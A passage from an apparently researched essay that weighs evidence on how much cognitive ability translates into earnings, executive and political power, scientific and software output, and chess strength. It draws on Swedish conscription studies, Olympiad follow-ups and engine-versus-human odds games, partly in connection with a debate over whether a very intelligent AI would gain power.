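Neither study counts dividends or capital gains, though, which an owner can often take instead of a salary. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, studied Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975. An extra SD of ability went with about 20% more labour income and, among men who had any capital income, about 80% more capital income. Allowing for inheritances did not change the estimate, and when they compared brothers, ability's link with capital income was still more than twice as strong as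 its link with labour income. Abler men also earned higher returns on their wealth, which is some evidence for the higher growth rate that Charlotte would need to overtake David.

So wages understate what able Swedes receive. This can explain the plateau only if able Finns move less of their income out of wages, a possibility Terviö raises but does not test. He also suggests that future top earners in Sweden may have taken the test less seriously. Swedes sat it before their service began, and Finns in the first weeks of service. This too is only a suggestion, and it isn't obvious why the future top tenth would be more careless than other Swedes.

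The choice of men is a more likely explanation. Terviö's strictest sample has 336,000 men, from birth years in which the army's records cover about 80% of those born in Finland. Keuschnigg and colleagues started with 670,203 men who entered the Swedish labour market between 1991 and 2003, but kept fewer than a tenth of them. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023), a blog post that quotes the selection rules, points out that the top 1% is only about 590 men. The rules also admit men who took the test between 1971 and 1977. Those men were already over 30 in 1991, so they either started full-time work late or entered the records late, and they may not be typical of Swedish top earners. Finding out would require repeating the analysis on complete Swedish birth years. The data exist, since Bastani and colleagues had scores for nearly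 1.3 million men.

Keuschnigg and colleagues started with a different explanation, that family background and luck outweigh ability at the top. They build on a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, which Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains. In the model, simulated people try something repeatedly, and each success makes the next one more likely. Highly skilled people succeed nearly every time, so an early success helps them little. A moderately skilled person with a lucky start can do much better than skill alone would allow. Because moderately skilled people are far more common, they take many of the very top places, and average skill there can be lower than slightly further down.

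The model produces a curve like the Swedish one, but only if luck can make bigger jumps than skill. Ordinary bell-curve luck would only make the line less steep. The Swedish study also did not measure luck. Finns and Norwegians have rich parents and lucky breaks too, so the theory has to explain why these would flatten the curve only in Sweden, and Terviö says he cannot think of a reason.

### Chief executives

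Earnings are only a rough guide to power, since a surgeon may be paid more than a mayor. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) looks directly at who runs companies. It covers 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010. It counts a company as large if it has more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) in assets.

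The median chief executive of a large company had scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% in noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74%. Adams and colleagues then combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicts becoming a chief executive (58% for noncognitive ability, 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height). On this combined measure, the median large-company chief executive was in the top 5%.

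By these weights, a centimetre of height counted about as much as 0.9 IQ points. For Swedish chief executives, at least, height is a weaker predictor than intelligence, though Patel suspected that it might correlate better with extreme power.

A median in the top 17% for cognitive ability is well short of brilliance, but the odds were much more uneven than it suggests. The table below uses the shares that Adams and colleagues report. The last column is the third divided by the second.

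| Cognitive score | Share of all men | Share of large-company chief executives | Chance compared with men in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 75% | 31% | 0.4 times |
| 7 | 13% | 31% | 2.4 times |
| 8 | 8% | 21% | 2.6 times |
| 9 | 4% | 17% | 4.3 times |

A man who scored 9 was about ten times as likely to run a large company as a man from the bottom three quarters. Still, the ratios in the paper imply only about 140 large-company chief executives, so only about one in 2,100 of the men who scored 9 became one during those seven years. The bottom row is based on about two dozen people, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

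More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. Adams and colleagues doubt that preference alone explains why most of them did not hold that job. Some had become doctors or teachers, but about a third, or 18,000, were managers in companies, and 3,610 of those ran smaller firms. For every large-company chief executive, there were more than 100 such men in lower management and about 25 running smaller companies. If preference were the only reason, nearly all of these managers would have had to choose a corporate career and then decide to stop partway up.

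The hundredfold surplus is weak evidence against the importance of these three traits, because there are so few posts. Even if every post had gone to one of those 60,000 men, more than 99% of them would have missed out. Stronger evidence is that half of the posts went to men outside the top 5%. If companies had chosen strictly by these traits, all 140 would have come from about the top 0.01%. Other factors mostly decide who gets the posts, and Adams and colleagues mention experience, connections and luck but don't measure them.

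The three traits explain even less about pay. Chief executives of large companies earned about 12 times as much as men in ordinary occupations, and still 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for the traits. On their logarithmic scale, the traits account for a tenth of the pay premium, compared with about a quarter of the premium for doctors, lawyers and engineers. Among chief executives, company size explains 39% of the variation in pay and the traits only 9%. A company twice as large paid its chief executive about 21% more, close to the 26% in Gabaix and Landier's model. Adjusting for the traits hardly changed this, so most of the pay seems to come with the job.

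Among chief executives, pay did keep rising with ability. Adams and colleagues checked whether very high intelligence might be a handicap by splitting the highest scorers into groups of about 1% of the population each, and the relation stayed close to a straight line. These data are also Swedish, so whatever flattened the curve for top earners in general did not flatten it for chief executives.

The founders in the study most resemble Charlotte, who starts with less than David and has to catch up. Adams and colleagues found that founders who ran family firms scored 0.1 to 0.2 SD lower on the three traits than chief executives of companies outside family control. If cleverness were what let people build a company from nothing, founders should have scored higher than managers who took over an existing one. Founding a firm may depend more on nerve and appetite for risk, which the army did not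 test.

American estimates are higher than the Swedish ones. Adams and colleagues cite an estimate that 38.6% of the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies are in the top 1% for ability, while only 17% of large-company chief executives in Sweden were in the top 4%. But in the American estimate, ability was inferred from which university people attended, and a university place can also reflect family money. Some of the gap may still be real, because American companies are larger.

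### Politicians, doctors and lawyers

Dal Bó and colleagues collected records on more than 200,000 candidates for Swedish town councils and the national parliament between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won a seat. They also had test scores from military conscription for the men born between 1951 and 1980. Mayors' cognitive ability scores were 0.68 SD above the average man's, and members of parliament's were 0.84 SD above. Unsuccessful candidates scored lower than elected councillors, who scored lower than mayors.

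Barak and Edelman reproduce a table from this study that sets politicians beside other elite occupations.

| Swedish men | Average score (1 to 9) | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
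| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

These figures suggest another possible reason for the Swedish plateau, which is that the mix of occupations changes as pay rises. The plateau starts at about 600,000 kronor a year, according to Fortune (2023), which is close to what the average doctor earns. Above that level there are presumably fewer doctors and more managers, who earn more and score lower. Finance may add to this, because Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You’re So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found that pay in finance rose extraordinarily over recent decades with no sign that the people there had become more talented. The changing mix could flatten the average score even if higher scorers earned more within each occupation. But Finland and Norway have doctors, managers and bankers too, so this explanation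 only works if their relative pay is different there.

Swedish politicians did not owe their high cognitive scores mainly to their families. When Dal Bó and colleagues compared them with their own siblings, 70% of their lead over the general population remained. Councillors' fathers had incomes almost exactly like those of the population as a whole, and the fathers of mayors and members of parliament differed only a little more. The fathers of doctors and chief executives were much richer than average. Councillors from the poorest quarter of families outscored men of similar background by 0.50 SD, compared with 0.39 SD for councillors from the richest quarter.

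The Swedish evidence supports the overtaking claim better than anything in the pay data. People who started with little reached public office, and they tended to be abler than the people they grew up with. But public office is granted power, and it is unusually easy to reach without money in Sweden, because public funds pay for most campaigning and candidates run on a party's list. A bright young man from a poor family might do worse where candidates have to pay for their own campaigns.

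The parties do much of the selecting. Candidates at the top of a party's list scored higher than those further down. This pattern was stronger in towns with closer elections, as one would expect where a small advantage can decide who governs.

Wanting the job matters more in politics than it seems to in business. Towns that paid their mayors more, relative to local earnings, had abler people in top posts. The people who entered politics from occupations where pay rises steeply with age were a less able selection, presumably because the ablest had the most to lose by leaving. But local parties with almost no chance of winning a full-time post still attracted people who scored well above their neighbours. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that many of these people must care about politics for its own sake.

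Higher test scores do not always go with more power. Swedish mayors score slightly lower than members of parliament, yet Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member. Swedish towns together spend about a quarter of national income and employ a fifth of the workforce.

### Ability and performance in the job

Ability may help people win a post without helping them do the job better. Industrial psychologists have tried to test whether it does by correlating employees' test scores with their job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. For many years the standard figure was a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Wahlkrantz and Melin still describe ability tests as strong predictors of performance, citing Schmidt and Hunter.

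Much of that figure comes from an upward adjustment by researchers. Employers have ratings only for the people they hired. If they turned away low scorers, the people they hired differ less in ability than the applicants did, which makes the correlation too small. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had applied large adjustments to studies that did not need them, especially studies of existing staff hired without using the test. Their revised estimate for cognitive ability was 0.31, compared with 0.42 for structured interviews.

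In-Sue Oh and colleagues replied in 2023 that existing staff are a selected group too, since employers screen people in other ways and poor performers leave. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran defended the corrections on similar grounds. The dispute may never be fully settled, because it depends on how much selection took place in hundreds of old studies that often did not record it. On either figure, though, an extra SD of ability goes with roughly a third to a half of an SD in job performance, which is a useful advantage for an employer but not a disproportionate one.

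The link with leadership looks even weaker. *Intelligence and Leadership* (2004), by Timothy Judge and colleagues, combined 151 samples and found a corrected correlation of 0.27. The correlation was higher when people judged a leader's intelligence by impression than when the leader took a written test. This fits Hobbes's view that followers reward a reputation for prudence.

Followers may prefer leaders who are not too clever. John Antonakis and colleagues (2017) studied 379 middle managers and found that ratings of their leadership peaked at an IQ of about 120. Adams and colleagues found no such peak in the pay of Swedish chief executives. The two results are compatible if very clever managers impress boards more than they impress colleagues, but neither team tested this.

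### Does power pass over the cleverest?

Barak and Edelman take the Swedish table as a sign that leading people depends less on raw ability than medicine or research does. They argue that societies do not pick their cleverest members as leaders, so there is little reason to expect a very intelligent AI to become one.

The average scores accurately describe who holds these posts, but the doctors' high average partly reflects how people get into medicine. Swedish universities admit students on their school grades, and medicine is hard to get into, so low scorers rarely become doctors, whether or not they could do the work. Company boards and electorates don't set an entrance exam. If boards did, the average score of chief executives would rise even though the demands of the job had not changed.

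Although members of parliament have a lower average score than doctors, a man's chance of being elected can still rise steeply with ability. If members' scores had the same spread as other men's, an average 0.84 SD higher would mean that each extra SD of ability multiplied a man's chance of a seat by e^0.84, or about 2.3. A man 2 SD above average would be more than five times as likely to be elected as an average man. For doctors, who average about 1.2 SD above other men, the same calculation gives a factor of eleven. So ability counts for more in getting into medicine than into parliament, but it counts for a good deal in both.

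Other traits explain some of the gap. Academic economists and political scientists have among the lowest leadership scores of the groups that Dal Bó and colleagues compared, while mayors score 0.7 SD above the average man. In the study by Adams and colleagues, the interview score counted nearly twice as much as the cognitive score in predicting who became a chief executive. This supports Barak and Edelman if intelligence means what the army's written test measures. It helps them much less against someone like Bostrom, who counts social intuition as part of intelligence, because by that definition the interview also measured some of a person's intelligence.

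The bigger problem for their argument is that the table shows only who gets the jobs, not how well they do them. The average scores would be the same even if chief executives who scored 9 ran companies far better than those who scored 6.

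## Exceptional producers in science, mathematics and software

Researchers can count a scientist's papers or time a programmer more easily than they can judge how well a chief executive or a member of parliament does the job. Science, mathematics and software therefore allow a more direct test of how much people differ in what they achieve, and of how much ability contributes to those differences.

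### How unequal output is

Industrial psychologists long assumed that job performance follows a bell curve, and some dropped unusually productive employees from their data because they did not fit the curve. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) tested this assumption by comparing how well a bell curve and a power law fit 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The power law fit better in all 54 academic fields, all 42 groups of entertainers and 31 of 42 groups of politicians.

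In a power law, the number of people who reach a given output falls by the same factor each time that output doubles:

share of people who produce at least x = x^(−k)

If k is 2, doubling the minimum number of papers leaves a quarter as many people. Of 10,000 researchers with at least one paper, 2,500 would have at least two, 100 would have at least ten, and one would have at least a hundred. A bell curve would have almost no one that far above average. For three of the samples, the table compares the number of people expected on a bell curve to be more than three SDs above average with the number O'Boyle and Aguinis found.

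| Group | Output | Bell curve predicts | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,006 agriculture researchers | 10 or more papers in leading journals in 9.5 years | 35 | 460 |
| 3,313 Grammy nominees | More than 10 nominations | 5 | 64 |
| 8,976 members of the US House of Representatives | More than 13 terms | 13 | 173 |

In each group, about 13 times as many people reached the mark as a bell curve predicts. But a bell curve is a poor benchmark here. The agriculture researchers averaged 1.9 papers with an SD of 2.5, so a bell curve would have 23% of them writing fewer than zero papers. O'Boyle and Aguinis also left out everyone who had no papers or nominations, and gave every co-author credit for a whole paper. Terms in the House are an especially doubtful measure of performance, since a sitting member has the fame and contacts that come with the office.

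A power law can also fit better than a bell curve without fitting well. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven kinds of curve on 229 samples, including most of the earlier ones, and concluded that 75% of the samples probably had an exponential tail. This means the number of people falls by the same factor with each extra paper, rather than with each doubling of the number of papers, as in a power law. If the number halved with each extra paper, then of 10,000 researchers with at least one paper, about 20 would have at least ten and nobody would have a hundred. Stars would still be far more common than on a bell curve, but the most extreme ones that a power law predicts would be missing.

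This result is not very secure either. Statistical tests alone left 59% of the samples undecided, and Joo and colleagues settled most of those with rules that favour simpler and less flexible curves. It does seem safe to conclude that output in science, entertainment and sport is much more unequal than a bell curve allows. But a bell curve was the best choice for several samples of bank tellers and factory workers. A teller can serve only the customers who walk in, which limits how much the best tellers can outperform the rest.

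In *Star Performers in Twenty-First Century Organizations*, Aguinis and O'Boyle (2014) argue that changes in the nature of work have produced "star performers", the few people who contribute a disproportionate amount of output. If so, inequality in people's output depends partly on the jobs they do, and could change even if the people stayed the same.

### Talent or cumulative advantage

Output can be far more unequal than talent. One possible explanation is cumulative advantage, in which success makes further success more likely, as in Denrell and Liu's model. A researcher with a well-known paper gets grants, students and a better post, which all help produce more papers.

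In a simple model, two equally able researchers start with one paper each, and each new paper goes to one of them at random, with chances in proportion to the number of papers they already have. In the long run, every division of the papers is equally likely, so half the time one researcher ends up with at least three quarters of them. An observer would probably call that researcher the more talented.

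Small differences in ability can also multiply, as in Kremer's O-ring model. Suppose a good paper requires eight things, such as finding a problem, solving it and explaining the answer clearly. A researcher who is 50% better than another at each would produce about 26 times as much (1.5^8). Output could then be extremely unequal even if every skill followed a bell curve.

Under cumulative advantage, the leader's yearly output should pull further ahead over time. If the leader is simply faster, the gap in total output grows but the ratio between the totals stays about the same. Joo and colleagues take exponential tails as a sign of steady differences in speed. But very different processes can produce the same curve, so the shape of a distribution is weak evidence about its cause. Measuring ability before careers begin is a better way to separate the two explanations.

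### Mathematical ability measured at school

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. Each country enters up to six contestants, who work alone on six problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced what became of all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. Their average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. Most of them would presumably have got the top score on the Nordic army tests, so the contest can distinguish between people who would score the same on those tests.

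Agarwal and Gaule report that even among these contestants, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations over a career. At that rate, a score one standard deviation higher is associated with about a third more publications and 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

Much of this gain seems to arise because higher scorers are more likely to become mathematicians. About 22% of contestants took a doctorate in mathematics, and each extra point raised the chance by about one percentage point. If people without the doctorate publish no mathematics, and the extra people who take one because of a higher score publish as much as others who hold it, these extra doctorates account for about four fifths of the rise in publications. The score reflects interest and practice as well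 as ability, since a teenager who loves mathematics is likely to train harder for the contest and to study the subject later.

Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists who took a doctorate with about 89,000 other people who earned mathematics doctorates between 1990 and 2010. The medallists published more and were cited more, even compared with graduates of the ten leading departments. The gap was far wider for the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, which a gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win as a graduate of a leading department.

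This is the most striking figure in the study, but it depends on only about nine people, the roughly 0.2% of contestants who won a Fields Medal. The prize is also limited to mathematicians up to the age of 40, which favours people who start early. The figure doesn't show that ability suddenly matters more at the very top, since able people would have much better odds of rare successes even with an ordinary correlation between ability and success.

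*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) extended the comparison to physics, chemistry, informatics and biology olympiads and to 126 scientific awards. Former contestants made up 5% of the people who won these awards between 2010 and 2023, and about 13% of the winners in mathematics. One in 56 gold medallists from the mathematics olympiad won a major award, compared with one in 862 former undergraduates of Caltech, the most successful university in the comparison.

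The other contests predicted awards much less well. Mathematics contestants won 82% of the awards that went to former contestants, including 11 awards in other fields. Agarwal and colleagues found only one winner from the chemistry olympiad and none from biology. This may be because school contests in those subjects test knowledge that has little to do with running a laboratory, or because biologists need longer to gain recognition. Even so, among the top 100 scorers in each subject in 2000, 66% of the chemistry contestants and 48% of the biology contestants went on to earn doctorates.

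The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, is the long-run study of very able 13-year-olds mentioned earlier. Its founders gave them a university entrance test meant for 17-year-olds, which was hard enough to separate the top 1% from the top 0.01%. In 2014 the psychologists David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 participants, who were then about 50. Of these, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or very large companies. Both figures are many times higher than for the general population. Still, the great majority of participants did not go on to run a large organisation, and many presumably never tried.

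### Ability and a poor start

Agarwal and Gaule found that Olympiad contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They estimate that coming from a low-income country reduced output as much as scoring 12 points lower, which is more than one standard deviation.

Most of that loss occurs because fewer of these contestants take a doctorate. They were no more likely than others to work in other academic fields or hold visible jobs in industry. Agarwal and Gaule could not tell whether the cause was weaker universities, better-paid work elsewhere, or especially hard training for the contest, which would have raised students' scores above their real ability. If contestants from all poorer countries had produced as much as those from rich ones, the whole group would have had 10% more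 publications and 17% more citations.

Studies of inventors have found a similar pattern across whole populations. In Finland, Philippe Aghion and colleagues linked army test scores to patents. According to Agarwal and colleagues, being in the top 10% for IQ raised a man's chance of becoming an inventor by 2 to 3 percentage points, when the average chance was 1%. In the United States, Alex Bell and colleagues found that children with good mathematics scores at about age eight were also more likely to hold patents later. But children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes.

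The ratio is larger for family income than for ability, partly because the income ratio is for the top 1% of families and the ability ratio is for the top 10% of test takers. Both studies suggest that ability gives people a much better chance of inventing something, but that many able people never get far enough to use it. This makes it harder for Charlotte to overtake David from a poor start, because she lacks the advantages that would turn her ability into results, such as good universities and parents who know inventors.

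### The ten-times programmer

Software engineers often say that the best programmers are ten times as productive as others. The claim goes back to an experiment that Sackman, Erikson and Grant reported in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968). They tested whether people work faster at a terminal or when they hand in a job and wait two hours for the result. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote and debugged two programs, one to solve equations and one to find the way through a maze. The terminal was faster, but the differences between people were much larger. The slowest programmer needed 170 hours to debug the equation program and the fastest needed 6, a ratio of 28 to 1.

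Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, went back to the original data. The figure of 28 came from pooling programmers who used the terminal with programmers who had to wait for their results. Within either group, the largest ratio was 14 to 1. Some of the slowest programmers had also written in machine-level code instead of the recommended language, and without them the ratio fell to 9.5 to 1.

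That is close to ten, but it compares the best person with the worst. Later accounts sometimes omit this detail. For example, *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), an article by Bill Nichols of the Software Engineering Institute, describes the usual range of 10 to 28 as a comparison between top and average performers.

A best-to-worst ratio also grows with the size of the group. Prechelt collected data from 61 experiments with 614 people and found that the standard deviation of working times was typically about half the average time. If times with that spread follow a lognormal curve (their logarithms form a bell curve), the slowest of 12 people will typically take about 5 times as long as the fastest. The ratio is about 11 among 100 people and about 21 among 1,000, even though the underlying spread is the same. Prechelt therefore preferred to divide each group in two and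 compare typical people from the slower and faster halves. The slower one usually took about twice as long.

Part of even that difference comes from variation in each developer's own performance rather than stable differences between people, since anyone can misread a task or lose an afternoon to one obscure bug. *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* (Jørgensen, 2023) analysed four data sets in which all the developers had completed the same tasks to an acceptable standard. The better half were on average 2.44 times as productive as the others, but about 30% of the variation was in the same developer's results across different tasks. Removing it would reduce the ratio to roughly 2.1.

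Researchers disagree about whether the extreme performers are mostly very good or very bad. Nichols found that a few very poor performances accounted for most of the differences, and Sackman and colleagues also saw a long tail of slow programmers, but Jørgensen found a long tail of very productive ones. A difference in measures helps reconcile these findings, because Nichols's predecessors measured hours per task, while Jørgensen measured tasks per hour. On a lognormal curve, both measures have a long upper tail, so the same group can include a few very slow programmers and a few very fast ones.

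Jørgensen found no sign that the better developers increased their lead with experience. The ratio between them and the rest seemed to stay about constant, which is evidence against cumulative advantage, at least for set tasks.

Tenfold differences in output do appear in records of real work. Jørgensen cites a study of almost 200 programmers who worked on one company's software over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, or on average about ten times as many per person as the rest. One person completed 8.3%. But some programmers worked on the software only part of the time, and the totals depend on who got which tasks. Someone who is twice as fast and works on the software five times as long will finish ten times as many tasks.

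Set tasks may also hide some of the advantage of skill, because a developer in an experiment cannot decide to write a different program or point out that the customer doesn't need one. In another case that Jørgensen describes, one developer delivered a good web project in less than a week, while others took weeks or months. The best-supported figure is a factor of about two for the same small job. Larger factors are plausible where people choose their own methods, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

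### Who gains from a discovery

None of these studies measured power. The closest evidence concerns money, and it suggests that innovators keep very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept 2.2% of the gains from new technology in American business since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. He concluded that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

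The 2.2% comes from two other estimates. Innovators at first capture about 7% of the value of an innovation, and their share then shrinks by about a fifth each year, to 5.6% after one year, 4.5% after two and less than 1% after ten, while the public goes on benefiting. Nordhaus (2005) repeated the analysis for major industries in a later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the value.

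Investors have sometimes expected innovators to keep far more of the value they create. Nordhaus calculated that if the internet entrepreneurs of the late 1990s had kept 90% of the value they created, their firms would have become worth about $6 trillion more. That is close to what the stock market added between 1995 and 2000, before the crash.

An innovator who keeps 2.2% of the value of an invention worth $1 trillion to the world receives $22 billion, enough to buy a good deal of influence. The estimate is an average over the whole economy, and some innovators keep much more than others. But it does show that creating a lot of value doesn't necessarily bring control of a lot of wealth.

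Patel makes the same point with the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick, who developed the high-pressure steam engine. In 1804, one of his locomotives hauled the world's first train, at an ironworks in Wales. Trevithick died poor in 1833 and was buried in an unmarked grave. Patel argues that the gains went to Britain, which had many people like Trevithick and used what they built to outcompete other countries.

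Trevithick took out a patent with his cousin Andrew Vivian in 1802. A later business partnership went bankrupt in 1811 with debts of £4,000, most of which Trevithick repaid without his partner's help. James Watt, who improved an earlier kind of steam engine, did much better. Parliament extended his patent to 1800, and his partner, Matthew Boulton, was a capable manufacturer. Two cases prove little, but Watt's fortune seems to have owed at least as much to Parliament and Boulton as to any superiority as an engineer.

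Discoveries spread because many people can use the same idea at once, and because their discoverers usually have to reveal them to gain anything. A mathematician who hides a proof gets no credit for it. A manufacturer has to sell its product, and a rival can buy one and take it apart. Employees change jobs and take what they know with them. Once several firms can make the same thing, they compete on price until the buyers get most of the benefit. Everyone can then do more than before, but the discovery has given no one much advantage over the others.

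Secrecy can prevent this when customers don't need to see how something works. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons and midwives in London, kept their design for obstetric forceps secret for more than a century and attended royal births. A software company can keep a program secret by running it on its own computers and selling only the results. Patents protect inventions that are easier to copy, usually for 20 years from the application. In exchange, the inventor must publish how the invention works. Enforcing a patent also requires enough money to sue people who copy the invention.

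Owning something scarce that the idea depends on, such as a factory, a mine or a large body of customers, can work better than either, because the owner can profit even when everybody knows the idea. But the owner is often not the person who had the idea. Employment contracts usually give a programmer's code to the employer, so a programmer who does the work of ten adds more to the company's power than to their own.

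Not all technology that former olympiad contestants helped create gives its makers power over the people who use it. Guido van Rossum, who won a bronze medal in mathematics, created the programming language Python and let anyone use it for free. Python has changed how millions of people work, but van Rossum cannot stop any of them from using it. Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, who also took part in olympiads, were on the founding team of OpenAI, which mostly keeps its AI models on its own computers and sells access to them, so it can cut off a customer by closing their account.

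## Chess: what skill, thinking time and extra pieces are worth

In chess, organisers can give one player more time, or remove some of a player's pieces before the game starts, while keeping everything else the same. This lets researchers estimate how much of one advantage makes up for a lack of another, which career records almost never allow.

### What a rating measures

Most chess organisations use a rating system designed by the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts a player's expected score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point. Against an opponent whose rating is D points lower, the expected score is

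1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |
| 800 points | 99% |

Each additional 400 Elo points multiplies the odds by ten. If a player's strength is 10^(rating/400), this is the contest formula given earlier, with r equal to 1. A gap of 200 points predicts the same score between beginners as between grandmasters, so Elo points have a clearer meaning than IQ points. But the scale has no true zero, since adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. It also doesn't measure how good the moves are. As the computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot told CNRS News, a player can win while playing badly if the opponent plays even worse.

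The Elo formula assumes that odds multiply. If Ann scores ten times as many points as Bea when they play, and Bea does the same against Cleo, Ann should score a hundred times as many as Cleo. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in a magazine of the American Statistical Association, describes the model as restrictive but its predictions as fairly reasonable. Small errors can still add up over gaps of thousands of rating points.

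### How wide is the human range?

Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, and the gap between amateur play and random moves at 400 to 2,800. The second estimate comes from guesses on a question-and-answer website. On these figures, the human range could be anywhere from 0.7 to 5 times as wide as the gap between amateur play and random moves.

A program that picks its moves at random is hard to rate because it loses to almost everyone, and a player who always loses could have an arbitrarily low rating. The computer scientist Tom Murphy explains this problem in the Association for Computational Heresy's *SIGBOVIK 2019* (2019), a volume of partly joking papers. He solved it by holding tournaments among deliberately bad players, some of which mixed random moves with those of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The random player was rated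 about 477. In the forum thread *"random mover" chess programs*, a contributor found another random player rated 210 on a list of computer players.

Suppose a casual player is rated 1,000. The random player is then 500 to 800 points lower, while Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882, is about 1,900 points higher. These gaps support Grace's view. But both ratings for random play come from games between computers, and a different set of opponents could produce very different ratings. Some chess enthusiasts guess that random play rates between −2,000 and −500, which would make the gap below the casual player about as wide as the human range, or wider.

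The history of chess programs supports Grace without relying on random play. By her account, programs reached amateur level in the 1950s, roughly when research began, but reached world champion level only in 1997. If human players were nearly identical in skill, programs should have passed all of them within a few years.

Chess ratings reflect practice as well as ability. Carlsen has studied the game for most of his life, and much of his lead over a casual player presumably comes from that. So the wide range of chess skill doesn't show that people's general cognitive ability varies as widely.

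### More time to think

In *Useful data*, Stockfish's developers report a thousand games between two identical copies of the chess program, one with a minute per game and the other with eight. Both also got a little extra time for each move. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5. That is an advantage of 218 Elo points, or about 73 for each doubling of time.

The gain was larger in faster games. At ten seconds per game, the developers' results imply about 130 points per doubling. An older formula for the program Komodo, from the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, shows a similar decline. It puts the gain from doubling at

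100 × t^(−0.15)

points, where t is the number of seconds per move. This gives 94 points at 1.5 seconds, 67 at 15 seconds and 46 at a normal tournament pace. For today's best programs, the gain is almost nothing, according to Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*.

Much of this decline happens because good players draw more often. In the thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair found that the gain shrank much less when he left out draws. The Stockfish data show the same pattern. When the developers let one copy use eight processor threads instead of one, it gained 327 points at ten seconds per game but only 179 at a minute, because the weaker copy had enough time to draw more games it would otherwise have lost. The stronger copy won 107 games for each loss at the faster pace and 159 at the slower one. The second figure is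 rough because it rests on only three losses, but it gives no sign that extra thinking had stopped helping.

Extra thinking time can also make up for a worse program. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17, released three years later, to play as well in ten-second games, and about 16 times as long in one-minute games. The better program's advantage was therefore harder to match in longer games.

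People seem to play much better with more time. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimates that strong players perform about 600 rating points better in classical games, with 90 minutes per player and 30 more seconds for each move, than in blitz games, with three minutes per player and two more seconds for each move. The usual estimate is 500. Over 60 moves, a classical player has 24 times as long, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds 110 to 130 points. Kaufman's figure may be too high, because he compared different groups of players, and many of those in the classical games were young and probably better than their ratings.

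### Giving away pieces

Leela Chess Zero is a free program that learned chess by playing against itself. Volunteers have trained versions of it to play without a queen, rook or knight, and Kaufman runs them on his home computers so anyone can play against them online. Leela is in Charlotte's position because it starts with less than its opponent and has to make up for it by choosing better moves.

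The table combines results from the Jerusalem report with those of a knight-odds match described in Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

| Leela plays without | Time per player | Human opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | 39, 11, 9 |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players rated 1900 to 2463, average 2166 | 18, 8, 5 |
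| A knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 |
| Two knights | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Mostly juniors | 1, 3, 1 |

The classical games took place in Jerusalem in November 2025, with precautions against cheating and prize money for wins and draws. Leela started without one of its rooks and also had less time than its opponents, because it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Games in which Leela started with all its pieces would be less informative, since nobody doubts that it would win nearly all of them.

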